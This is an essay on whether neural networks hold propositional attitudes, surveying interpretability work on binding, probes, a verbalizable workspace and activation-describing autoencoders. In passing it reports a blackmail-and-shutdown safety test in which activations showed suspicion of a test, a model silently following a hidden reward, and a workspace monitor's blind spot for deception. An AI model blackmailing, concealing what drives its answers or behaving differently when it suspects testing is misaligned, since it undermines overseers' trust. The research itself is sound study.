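A model could update its bindings as soon as a situation changes or only when it is queried. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied texts that placed objects in seven boxes, then added, removed or moved some, and ended with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". They trained linear classifiers on CodeLlama-13B's activations at the final word. Classifiers trained to identify which box each object in the text was in were right less than 30% of the time (chance was about 12%). Classifiers trained to identify only whether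 an object was in the box named in the final phrase were right nearly 90% of the time (chance was about 50%).

The model therefore seems to collect the relevant facts only when the question becomes clear. It also uses a crude shortcut for removals. When the jar is removed from Box 2, the model marks it as something not to give as an answer, whichever box the question concerns, instead of recording that it has left Box 2. Tang and colleagues used this finding to predict mistakes that existing tests had missed, and then confirmed that the model made them.

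*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) reports a similar result for swaps. Suppose Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and the text then swaps their contents. When asked about Box R, the Gemma and Llama models in the study follow the swap from Box R to Box S and retrieve the sock from the sentence that originally mentioned it, rather than rewriting both facts. In one Gemma model, 38 of the 672 attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) were enough to answer 89% of these questions.

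Before the question is asked, such a model may have no state that represents that Box R contains the sock. It has the original facts, the swap and a procedure for combining them, much as Cynthia had one stored sentence about her beer and a way to compare numbers. If being able to derive something quickly is enough for believing it, the model already tacitly believes that the sock is in Box R, but it hasn't yet formed the binding that would make the belief occurrent.

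### Productivity and systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought requires more than a collection of associations. It is productive, since there is no obvious limit to the number of different thoughts a person could have. It is also systematic, in that anyone who can think that the doctor treats the nurse can also think that the nurse treats the doctor. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation was that mental representations have parts and a syntax, as sentences do. They held that neural network theories are not committed to such representations. A network that had them would be one way of building a language of thought rather than an alternative to it.

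A defender of networks can reply that a network can bind features without a general-purpose grammar. To distinguish "the doctor treats the nurse" from "the nurse treats the doctor", it only has to mark two places, which it can do by order of mention or with a grid. None of these methods lets a network build sentences of any complexity, but the finite-dictionary argument fails even without that ability. Besides, no finite network or brain is strictly productive.

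Systematicity is harder to dismiss, because Fodor and Pylyshyn asked why it is so dependable. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, provide evidence that in networks it depends on training. They trained networks to complete sequences with the pattern ABA or ABB, then swapped each network's internal representations of the roles A and B. After the swap, 98% of answers switched to the other pattern if any token could fill either role in training, but almost none did if each token always had the same role. Networks trained with fixed roles and a vocabulary of only 100 tokens also failed when tokens took on reversed roles, though those with larger vocabularies handled the reversal.

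The same signs of role-based processing appeared in multilayer perceptrons, which are much simpler than transformers. On a separate task that paired entities with attributes, Li and Webb found that varied training data also encouraged binding IDs. Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly answer that a network whose systematicity depends on its training isn't guaranteed to be systematic. But the count of 99.9 million requires only that a network be able to keep the two propositions about the doctor and the nurse apart, which a network with the right training can do.

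### Beliefs about beliefs

The hardest propositions to bind are those that contain other attitudes. In "the doctor believes that the nurse fears that the clerk will resign," a whole proposition fills a place in a larger one. If the network represented only the set of active concepts, that set would fit 12 different propositions, because the three people can be arranged in six ways and "believes" and "fears" can be swapped.

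Nesting also makes the count grow much faster. Suppose the network with 1,100 features gains ten more, for attitudes such as believing and fearing. If any of the 1,000 entities can have any of these attitudes to any of the 99.9 million propositions, that adds 999 billion propositions, and attitudes to those add about 10 quadrillion more.

Smolensky's method allows nesting, since one grid can serve as the filler in a larger one, but the grids grow quickly. If each entity's vector has 1,000 numbers and there are three roles at each level, "the doctor treats the nurse" takes 3,000 numbers. Adding "the clerk believes that" brings the total to 9,000, and adding "the cook fears that" in front brings it to 27,000. A layer of 10,000 dimensions could represent the 27,000-number grid only in compressed form, with some errors.

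Wattenberg and Viégas propose a scheme that stays the same size. A network could use one matrix, M₁, for the person who has an attitude and another, M₂, for the content of the attitude. Leaving out the verbs, and writing c for the proposition that the clerk will resign, the example becomes

M₁ × doctor + M₂ × (M₁ × nurse + M₂ × c)

The network applies only M₁ to the doctor, but M₁ and then M₂ to the nurse. The two therefore end up in different directions, and swapping them changes the result. Each further level adds more directions to the same space, which increases interference. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for this in real networks but do not report observing it.

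The experiments on binding in language models described above concern simpler facts than who believes or fears what, such as who lives where or which box holds what. The closest evidence on attitudes comes from sentences with clauses inside them. GPT-OSS-20b was 94% accurate when McCoy and colleagues asked it to make sentences passive, including "The swimmer who the polite politician advised avoided the accountant near the clever gardener." It must have kept track of who advised whom as well as who avoided whom. But the inner clause only helps to identify the swimmer, and isn't something that anybody believes or fears.

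A model might also handle nested attitudes without representing them whole. Word order already shows that the doctor believes and the nurse fears, so a model that kept the words in order could work out the structure when a question required it, as models seem to do with the boxes. It could then answer questions about the doctor's belief correctly even if no single state ever represented that belief's full content.

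Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that separate slots for two entities could help a model track a user's beliefs alongside its own, which it would need to do to deceive someone. In the conversations they analyzed, however, the same slot held the current character whether the user or the model was describing it, so the slots didn't belong to particular speakers. The researchers also read traits such as patience from that slot, not beliefs.

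## Testing whether whole propositions can be read from activations

In most experiments on binding, researchers chose a question, such as where Bob lives, and traced how the model found the answer. A tool that read the bindings directly could list the propositions in an activation state without asking the model anything. Researchers have tried to build such a tool using trained classifiers, the model's own vocabulary, or a second language model that describes activations in ordinary sentences.

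### Joining names to attributes

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) worked with Tulu-2-13b, a version of Meta's Llama 2. Each of their texts described two people and gave each a country, an occupation and a food they like, for a total of six propositions, such as that Carol lives in Italy.

The method starts with separate probes for names, countries, foods and occupations. The country probe has 16 directions, one for each country. To find the direction for Italy, the researchers averaged the activations associated with Italy and subtracted the average over all the countries. At each token, the probe outputs the country whose direction overlaps most with the activation, or no country if every overlap is below a threshold.

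For one text, the probes might yield Carol, Samuel, Italy and Japan, which doesn't settle who lives where. To join them up, Feng and colleagues had to locate the binding tags in activation space. They took a text about two people and two countries and erased the tags by moving each pair to its midpoint, so that the model could only guess. Then they nudged one person's activations in a direction x and that person's country's in a direction y, with opposite nudges for the other pair. F(x, y) is the average probability that the model then gives the right country. Without any nudge it is 0.5, and it rises if x and y work as matching tags. The second derivatives of F,

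H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF,

show how strongly each pair of directions restores the binding. Of the layer's 5,120 dimensions, the 50 that mattered most were enough to exchange two people's tags.

The binding test compares names and attributes only within those 50 dimensions. For each attribute in the text, the procedure finds the most similar name and outputs a proposition. It assigns the relation based on the type of attribute, without reading it from the activations. If the attribute is a country, the relation has to be "lives in", because the texts contain no other relation between people and countries.

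The researchers trained the probes on texts with a fixed template, then tested them on versions that another language model had rewritten as stories and translated into Spanish. They also asked Tulu about each person and compared its answers with the probes' results. The table gives the share of texts for which each method got all six propositions right.

| Text | Probes | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
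| Template | 97% | 100% |
| Story | 55% | 93% |
| Story in Spanish | 26% | 40% |
| Template, with the instruction "Always answer the opposite" | 98% | 7% |
| Story in Spanish, after training the model to answer wrongly | 9% | 0% |

A less strict measure than getting all six right divides the number of propositions that appear in both the probe's list and the correct list by the number that appear in either. By this measure, the probes scored 0.90 on stories and 0.78 on Spanish stories. When the researchers replaced the 50 binding dimensions with random ones, the score on templates fell to 0.33. A method that found every name and attribute but attached only half the attributes to the right person would get the same score, so the probes needed the binding test to match attributes to people.

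The last two rows of the table show that a network can represent a proposition that it doesn't assert. Even in the bottom row, where the probes rarely got everything right, they scored 0.68 by the more lenient measure, while the model's answers scored zero. However, the probes output propositions without an attitude type, so the results suggest that the model represented what the text said, not that it believed the text.

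The probes were also less accurate on texts in which people's genders went against the stereotypes for their occupations, though asking the model was less accurate still. Feng and colleagues concluded that stereotypes influence both the binding and the answer. Part of the effect may come from the probe, since Dai and colleagues did notably better on these texts when they ran the same test with their grid method.

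### 4,260 propositions from 131 directions

The probes cover 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations, which make 60 × (16 + 41 + 14) = 4,260 propositions. They use only 131 directions for the names and attributes, plus the 50 binding dimensions. A text about two people can express any of about 127 billion sets of six propositions. This is a small but direct counterexample to the claim that each proposition needs its own feature. Counting all 4,260 propositions assumes that the method works for untested combinations, since a set of 512 texts, the size the researchers used, contains at most 3,072 propositions.

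The range is also fixed in advance, because somebody has to choose the lists and, as Chalmers points out, training a classifier requires knowing the ground truth. If a text said that Greg dreams of Italy and the model bound Greg to Italy, the procedure would output that Greg lives there. It also can't express that the doctor treats the nurse, because it matches people with attributes and doesn't mark which of two people does what.

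Feng and colleagues hope to add roles and changes of state. Changes of state may be difficult to read even with better probes. Tang and colleagues' classifiers could not find the current contents of every box at the final token, even in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. If the model works out an object's location only when a question calls for it, there may be no earlier proposition to read.

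Even within its range, the method works poorly on some texts. With three people, the binding test didn't clearly separate the second from the third. When a text introduced Alice and Bob and then gave the home country of "the latter" before that of "the former", the method got both countries right 44% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. In most of the errors, it assigned both countries to the same person, and ruling out such answers raised its accuracy to 76%.

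### The words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's whole vocabulary instead of a chosen list of concepts. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, gives each token a direction in activation space. Moving an activation in the direction for "orange" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "orange" at that point or later.

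To find these directions for a layer with activation h, the researchers calculated how small changes in h affect the final layer's activation and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

The model's matrix W converts its final activation into a score for every token. Each row of the product WJ is the direction for one token. The averaging picks out what the model is generally ready to output, rather than what it is about to output in one particular context.

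Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at a time. The verbalizable workspace, or J-space, is the set of activations formed by adding a few of these directions with positive weights. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations, but it has an outsized effect on what the model reports. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, it chose soccer. After they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, it said rugby.

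In a stricter version of this test, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the workspace, which accounted for 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. When they replaced the workspace part with that of another concept, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they made an equally large change to the remainder instead, the new concept was among the top five in 5% of trials.

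The workspace also holds content that the model isn't writing. When Sonnet was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was the top word across a range of layers. When it was told to evaluate 3² − 2 during the same copying task, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers.

These are good candidates for occurrent attitudes, but the workspace doesn't contain everything the model uses. When the model predicted the next word of a story set in the past, it kept to the story's tense, but "past" didn't appear in the workspace. The word appeared only if the model was asked when the story took place.

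A workspace with 25 active words drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has about 6 × 10⁹⁹ possible states. But a set of words, like a set of features, doesn't show who treats whom.

### Who treated whom

*A Bag of Concepts?* tested whether the workspace also records who fills which role. Each family of four sentences varied a person's role separately from their position in the sentence. In one family, the researchers followed each sentence with the question "Who treated someone?" and compared the probabilities that the model would answer "doctor" or "lawyer". The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the "doctor" probability to the "lawyer" probability.

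| Sentence | Doctor's role | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | Gives treatment | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | Gives treatment | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | Receives treatment | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | Receives treatment | −2.38 |

The sign depends on the doctor's role whether the doctor comes first or second, so averaging over the two positions removes the effect of word order.

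The main experiment tested Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT on 2,400 sentences each, built from three pairs (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) and four kinds of grammatical construction. The researchers trained classifiers to identify a person's role from the activations at the end of the sentence, taken about three-quarters of the way through each model's layers.

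The workspace part of an activation uses only 16 directions, so one would expect it to contain less information than the full activation. For a fairer comparison, the researchers also tested a random 16-dimensional subspace. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Classifier's input | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything outside the workspace | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
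| Random subspace | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

Removing the workspace part of the activations hardly affected the classifiers' performance, and they did worse with the workspace alone than with a random subspace. The same was true of more flexible classifiers.

The near-perfect scores came from classifiers trained and tested on the same pairs of people. When the researchers trained them on two pairs and tested them on the third, every classifier that used activations from the end of the sentence did worse than guessing. At the person's own token, accuracy on new pairs was 59% to 64% with the full activation and 51% to 52% with the workspace. So the roles of particular people are easy to read from the full activations, but the evidence for a general marker of who acts is much weaker.

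The model might still use information that a classifier can't find, so the researchers also removed the ten most active workspace directions and measured how much confidence fell on two kinds of question. Role questions were about who did what, while recall questions only required recalling which participant fitted a professional description. The researchers measured the damage specific to binding as the proportional loss of confidence on the role question minus the proportional loss on the recall question.

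Removing the workspace directions at the person's own token reduced Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy on roles from 99% to 74%, though the model still answered 92% of the recall questions correctly. The specific damage was 0.275, compared with 0.006 after removing ten random directions. Two other versions of the lens gave similar results. Removing the workspace directions at the end of the sentence had no such effect.

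Qwen's accuracy on roles barely changed, from 79% to 77%. *A Bag of Concepts?* also counts Gemma-3-12B as a model without specific damage, but that result seems inconclusive. The model's accuracy on roles fell from 88% to 74% at the person's token, but recall fell too, and the comparison didn't meet the researchers' requirement that the two questions be equally hard beforehand. Gemma-3-27B-IT is the one clear case of specific damage, but we can't tell from it why the models differ, because it is both the larger of the two Gemma models and the only one of the three trained to follow instructions.

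Removing the workspace could damage binding even in a model where roles couldn't be read from the workspace, because a process can depend on something that doesn't contain its result. For example, a driver who loses her glasses may miss her turn, even though the glasses contain no information about the route.

The researchers also pushed activations in directions that made the two Gemma models more likely to name a given person as the one who acted. This had no more effect on binding than pushing in the direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence. This result is weaker evidence than the classifiers provide, because a separate check, which should have turned one person into another, failed in all three models, so the edits may have been too weak.

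A count based on the workspace alone would therefore merge many distinct propositions. In the earlier example with 1,000 entities and 100 relations, it would find only half of the 99.9 million propositions. This would be an undercount, because the models usually answered the role questions correctly and their full activations distinguished the roles. *A Bag of Concepts?* points out that a safety monitor that read only the active words could confuse a model that is planning to deceive its user with a user who is planning to deceive the model.

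Each reading in the experiment came from one token at one layer. Following the workspace from token to token might recover more from the order in which words appear, but no single workspace state contains that information.

### Turning activations into sentences

Ordinary sentences can say who deceives whom. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that describes activations in sentences. One language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a text z of up to about 500 tokens. Another, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimizes

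L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. The score is the fraction of variance explained,

1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Both models start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only its earlier layers. At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received such an activation as input. The researchers therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 many text snippets, asked it to guess what a language model would be thinking at the end of each, and trained both models on the guesses. This gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for texts that led to better reconstructions, which raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

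Unlike the propositional probes, this method doesn't require a list of possible propositions. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, it declined to do so without mentioning that the situation might be a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Across eleven evaluations, such signs of suspicion were as common or rarer when the prompts were made more realistic, as one would expect if the descriptions tracked something real.

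The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. In the autoencoder for Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims that named a person or thing and 24% of claims about details. A proposition usually depends on such specifics, so a description can get the topic right and the proposition wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend placing more trust in claims that recur over several tokens. They also warn that the verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

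### What a good reconstruction proves

A high score shows that the text carries enough information to recover much of the activation, but not that the text is true or that the network held the proposition it states. Suppose a verbalizer swapped "France" and "Spain" in its descriptions, and the reconstructor learned to swap them back. Every description of either country would be wrong, yet the reconstructions would be just as good. The same is true of any consistent code, so reconstruction error alone can't favor accurate descriptions over coded ones. The training on Claude's guesses does favor them, as does a penalty that discourages the verbalizer from drifting into unreadable text.

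Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions for hidden codes by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French. These changes reduced the scores only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly relying on the descriptions' ordinary meaning. But in some early runs without the training on Claude's guesses, the text became garbled while the scores went up.

Other researchers later tested how much the starting guesses matter, using a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They first added a sentence to every guess declaring that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence from the descriptions within the first 100 of roughly 780 steps. When they instead had Claude work a love of Carthage into its guesses, the share of descriptions mentioning the city fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. Training therefore tends to remove material that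 doesn't help reconstruction.

False statements were much more persistent. The researchers asked Claude to write guesses that were related to the text but entirely false, then trained an autoencoder on them. Its final score was 0.68, against 0.70 for an autoencoder trained on honest guesses. Yet only 0.7% of its claims were accurate, compared with 7.6% for the one trained on honest guesses, which was down from 21% before reinforcement learning.

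One likely explanation is that even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that the reconstructor relies mostly on this part of a description. An autoencoder trained only on the last paragraph of each guess scored 0.67. False claims may also help the reconstructor if they vary consistently with the topic.

These results come from a small model and a small training set. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder makes many more accurate claims, but its reconstruction score is only about 0.61. Ranking the autoencoders by reconstruction would put the one whose claims are almost all false above the most accurate one.

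The part of an activation that distinguishes two propositions may also be small. A score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and in the workspace experiments, 6–7% of a concept's variance could control whether the model reported it. A reconstruction could therefore score well and still lose the difference between the doctor treating the nurse and the nurse treating the doctor. *A Bag of Concepts?* suggests comparing these autoencoders with the workspace but doesn't report such a test.

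Better evidence comes from editing a description of a model's activations and testing whether the model's behavior changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The descriptions of its activations did mention the reward, so the researchers edited them to say that even numbers were penalized. They then reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions and added the difference to the model's own activation at one token. This made the model give odd numbers more often than a random change to the activation did.

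The edited words concerned rewards and penalties, so the edit didn't work just by making the model repeat a word from the new text. This suggests that the original activation played part of the role of a belief that even numbers earn a reward. However, the model's choice of even numbers depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. In another experiment, replacing a planned rhyme on "rabbit" with one on "mouse" worked only about half the time.

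### What counts as two attitudes

Each method has its own standard for deciding that two activation states differ in content.

| Method | Two states differ in content if | "The doctor treats the nurse" and "the nurse treats the doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional probes | They give different pairs of a name and an attribute | Outside the method's range |
| Verbalizable workspace | They give different sets of active words | Usually the same |
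| Natural language autoencoder | Their descriptions have different meanings | Different, if the descriptions are accurate |

Probes give the most definite count, but only because someone has chosen the propositions beforehand. An autoencoder isn't limited to a preset list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 500 tokens. That isn't the number of propositions, because the verbalizer chooses its words partly at random and can describe one activation in several ways. Someone has to decide which descriptions mean the same thing, and the reconstruction score doesn't show whether "Ahmed is taller than Maria" and "Maria is shorter than Ahmed" express one proposition or two.

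Attitude types are even harder to read from activations. The probes don't output them. The workspace sometimes contains a relevant word, such as "fictional" when a model is playing a character, but a set of words doesn't show which proposition that word applies to. A description can use a verb such as "suspects" or "is planning", but the verb might reflect Claude's guesses about how a language model thinks.

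Functionalists would ask whether the two states have different causes and effects. The experiment with odd and even numbers comes closest to testing this, since it changed what the model apparently represented as rewarded and then measured its choices. Similar tests on other pairs of propositions could show which ones a network distinguishes, but each pair would need its own test, and 4,260 propositions already make about 9 million pairs.

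## When several propositions fit the same functional role

Sometimes two or more propositions fit a state's causes and effects equally well. In those cases, the causes and effects don't settle which proposition the state represents, although functionalists expect them to.

### Two units with interchangeable labels

Suppose a café uses a tiny network to retract its awning when it is both raining and windy. A rain gauge switches on hidden unit 1, and a wind gauge switches on hidden unit 2. Each hidden unit has a weight of 1 on the output unit, which fires only when its total input exceeds 1.5, so both hidden units must be on. We would naturally say that unit 1 represents that it is raining and unit 2 that it is windy.

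If we swap these labels, everything we said about the units' effects stays true. The "rain" state and the "wind" state still retract the awning together, and neither does so alone. A definition of the kind Lewis proposed would fit both labelings if it mentioned only effects. The units differ in their causes, since rain switches on unit 1 and wind switches on unit 2. Someone who had a perfect wiring diagram but didn't know what the gauges measured could not tell which unit represented rain and which represented wind.

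Most networks are less symmetrical. If the awning retracted only in rain without wind, the two units would need different weights, and the swapped labels would wrongly predict that it retracts in wind without rain. But one relabelling works on any network of on-off units, and nothing in the diagram rules it out. We can read "on" as false and "off" as true throughout, including at the gauges and the awning. The output is then false only when both hidden units are false, so on this reading a network that seemed to compute "and" computes "or".

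### Permutations and twisted desires

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam showed how to reinterpret the names and predicates of a whole language without changing when its sentences are true. Suppose there are only three people, listed as Ann, Bob and Cal. Each name is reinterpreted to refer to the next person on the list, with Ann following Cal. "Treats" is reinterpreted to apply to two people exactly when the person before the first treats, in the ordinary sense, the person before the second. "Ann treats Bob" is now about Bob and Cal, but it is still true exactly when Ann treats Bob. The same method works for every sentence and any number of things. A thinker whose inner symbols had these strange meanings could accept the same sentences in the same circumstances as everyone else.

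If propositions are sets of possible worlds, Putnam's reinterpretation doesn't change which proposition a sentence expresses, because the sentence is true in the same worlds as before. If propositions are structures built from concepts, a state that seemed to represent that Ann treats Bob might instead represent something about Bob and Cal. So the fine-grained view, which lets a network have more beliefs, is also more vulnerable to Putnam's argument.

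Coarse contents face a different argument, which changes beliefs and desires together. Suppose Maria thinks she has a 90% chance of staying dry with an umbrella and a 20% chance without one. If staying dry is worth 10 to her and getting wet is worth 0, taking the umbrella has an expected value of 9 and leaving it has one of 2. A second reading swaps "dry" and "wet" in both her beliefs and her desires, so that she wants to get wet and thinks an umbrella gives her a 90% chance of it. The expected values are still 9 and 2, so both readings predict that she takes the umbrella.

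What Maria perceives seems to count against the swapped reading, which implies that standing in a downpour makes her believe she is dry. A subtler alternative is that she wants to be dry until the year 2100 and wet from then on, and believes that umbrellas will start to attract rain that year. Nothing she has perceived or done so far counts against this.

### Six mice and sixteen groupings

Elliott, in *Of Mice and Madmen*, calls this problem role indeterminacy, because several systems of beliefs and desires fit the same role. His own argument concerns occupant indeterminacy, in which several physical states fit the same role. Lewis required a state to play its role only in most members of a population, because he wanted to allow for people whose pains or desires have unusual effects. Elliott argues that far too many physical states meet this requirement.

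He imagines six mice, each with five neurons of two types, a and b. Mouse psychology has only two mental states, which typically cause a-like and b-like behavior. Three mice have mostly a-type neurons and show a-like behavior, while the other three have mostly b-type neurons and show b-like behavior. The sensible grouping puts the first three in one mental state and the rest in the other. But if "typically" allows one exception per state, a grouping can misplace at most one mouse from each trio, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 acceptable groupings. Every mouse is in one mental state under some of these groupings and in the other under the rest.

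In a population as large as humanity, one person makes almost no difference to what is typical. So for any person and any coherent set of beliefs and desires, there is probably a best-fitting interpretation on which the person has them. Elliott thinks this shows that Lewis's definitions need repair, not that functionalism is false. One repair is to prefer interpretations with fewer exceptions, but this would rule out the unusual cases Lewis wanted to allow, such as a paralyzed person who feels pain without flinching. Another is to prefer natural physical states, such as having mostly a-type neurons, to gerrymandered ones. This works only if people's brains share suitable natural states and someone can explain what makes a state natural.

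Researchers who study one artificial network don't need a population, because they can run the same weights on as many inputs as they like. But if they allow exceptions, they face a similar problem. A state defined as strong activity along a direction, except on one arbitrarily chosen run, would fit a functional role about as well as the same state defined without the exception. A preference for natural states would rule out the first definition, and interpretability researchers already rely on such a preference when they look for directions.

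### Nature, causes and history

Lewis answered role indeterminacy by restricting what anyone can believe or want. "Especially gruesome gerrymanders are prima facie ineligible", he wrote in *Reduction of Mind*. For example, being dry is a more natural thing to want than being dry until 2100 and wet afterward. But rain is no more natural than wind, so this reply doesn't help with the café's network. Elliott points out that it doesn't help with occupant indeterminacy either, because it restricts contents, not the physical states that carry them.

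Causal links to the world do distinguish rain from wind, but a causal chain has many links, and a state can carry information about several of them. Pautz (2021), in *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, imagines a planet where every black object contains a red one, every white object contains a green one, and a fast chemical process keeps the outer and inner colors in step. A brain state there could track the outer color or the inner one. A precise causal relation could pick out only the outer color, but a slightly different relation would pick out the inner one. Pautz uses the case to argue against causal theories of conscious experience, because he thinks the character of experience cannot be indeterminate in this way. He leaves open whether thought can be. For a language model, the chain might run from rain, through somebody's report of it, to the word "rain" in the input.

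A common way to choose between the links is to ask what the state was selected for. On this view, a frog's brain state represents flies because carrying information about flies helped the frog's ancestors survive, and training can play the same part for a network. The conference abstract *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes that content depends instead on what people use the system for. It compares a network's components to the minerals that helped Roman concrete withstand seawater. The minerals served the builders' purpose even though the builders knew nothing about them. On either view, the state might represent rain rather than the word "rain". But both views make content depend partly on facts outside the network, so two networks with identical weights could have different attitudes if people had trained or used them differently.

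Another reply is to consider information and use together. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the same three conditions for representation as Millière and Buckner: information, use and the possibility of error. Unit 1 meets these conditions for rain, including the possibility of error, since a faulty gauge could switch it on under a clear sky. It wouldn't ordinarily meet them for wind, but if it never rained there without wind, unit 1 would carry some information about both.

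### Causal abstraction

Interpretability researchers have a formal version of this test called causal abstraction, a theory of when a network implements an algorithm. It requires a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, such that changing an activation has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the theory with a task about two pairs of pictures. The right answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. With same(x, y) equal to 1 if x and y match and 0 if they don't, one algorithm for the task is:

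B₁ = same(A₁, A₂)

B₂ = same(A₃, A₄)

C = same(B₁, B₂)

Suppose the first pair is two diamonds and the second is a smile and a frown. Then B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0 and the answer, C, is 0. To test whether a network has a counterpart of B₂, a researcher runs it on another input whose second pair does match, then copies the activation that supposedly encodes B₂ into the original run. The network should now answer yes, as the algorithm would if B₂ were 1. A mapping's score is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. A perfect score seems to show that the network has a state representing that the second pair matches.

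Trained networks rarely keep each variable in separate units, so researchers usually search for a mapping, such as a rotation of activation space, that separates them. The result depends on how much freedom they have in this search. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any mapping is allowed, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions:

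- The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
- Every layer gives different inputs different states.
- For each possible output, every layer has some state that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Nikolaou and colleagues' result about prompts suggests that transformers meet the second condition, at least with exact arithmetic. The theorem is easier to understand if we think of the mapping as a lookup table. No two inputs share a state, so a complicated enough mapping can pair each state with the values the algorithm's variables would have for that input. It can also pair each altered set of values with a state that leads to the right output. The mapping then performs most of the algorithm's computation.

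Sutter and colleagues also trained mappings of this kind. One task was to complete sentences in which two people find something and one gives it to the other. Nonlinear mappings got perfect scores on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. On the task about matching pairs, the most complex mapping scored over 80% on an untrained network. But the mappings for the sentence task did badly when test sentences used new names, which suggests they depended on particular names. Linear mappings came close to a perfect score only on a fully trained model.

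Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They are even willing to say that all these networks implement all these algorithms, because each mapping would in principle let someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains something. For example, a circuit might compute B₁ and, separately, compute the answer C directly from the four pictures. Since C = same(B₁, B₂), we can recover B₂ as same(B₁, C). A mapping can therefore give the circuit a variable for whether the second pair matches, although no part of the circuit computes it. To change this variable alone, we would have to replace the rule that produces the answer.

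Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation should predict what the system will do in new cases. If a child solves the task because she has a general way of comparing two things, she should succeed with arrows as well as faces. A mapping that fits only the examples used to find it gives no reason to expect success on new ones. This is a good reply to the objection from lookup tables, but it doesn't help us choose between two mappings that predict equally well. It also makes representation depend partly on what we want to explain, as Geiger and colleagues acknowledge.

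### Information in one place, use in another

The theorem doesn't apply if only linear mappings are allowed, but linear mappings can also give spurious results. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an added unit that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman. Nothing later in the model responds to this unit, so the model behaves as before. A direction elsewhere in the model controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

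Suppose the added unit, g, is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman". The number direction, s, is −1 for both, and the verb is plural when s is above zero. A linear mapping can replace g and s with their sum, s + g, and difference, s − g. For the man, the sum is −4 and the difference is 2. For the woman, the sum is 2. Copying the woman's sum into the man's sentence gives a sum of 2 and a difference of 2, so s is now 2. The model then writes "are" instead of "is", as if the subject's gender determined the verb's number.

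The same paper reports that a standard search for linear mappings found combinations like this in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. So the model has to use the information that a mapping includes, and it isn't enough for the mapping to combine that information with something else the model uses.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found a group of 12 units that a small Qwen model used but that seemed to carry no relevant information. Setting the units to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, but replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The units' activity hardly varied between questions, so it could not have encoded which city to name.

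### Incompatible explanations of one network

Even a complete search of a network can find several explanations that fit. An exclusive "or" is true when exactly one of P and Q is true. A network could compute it by checking for "P or Q" and then ruling out "P and Q". It could also check for "P but not Q" and for "Q but not P", and accept either. These two methods give the intermediate states different contents.

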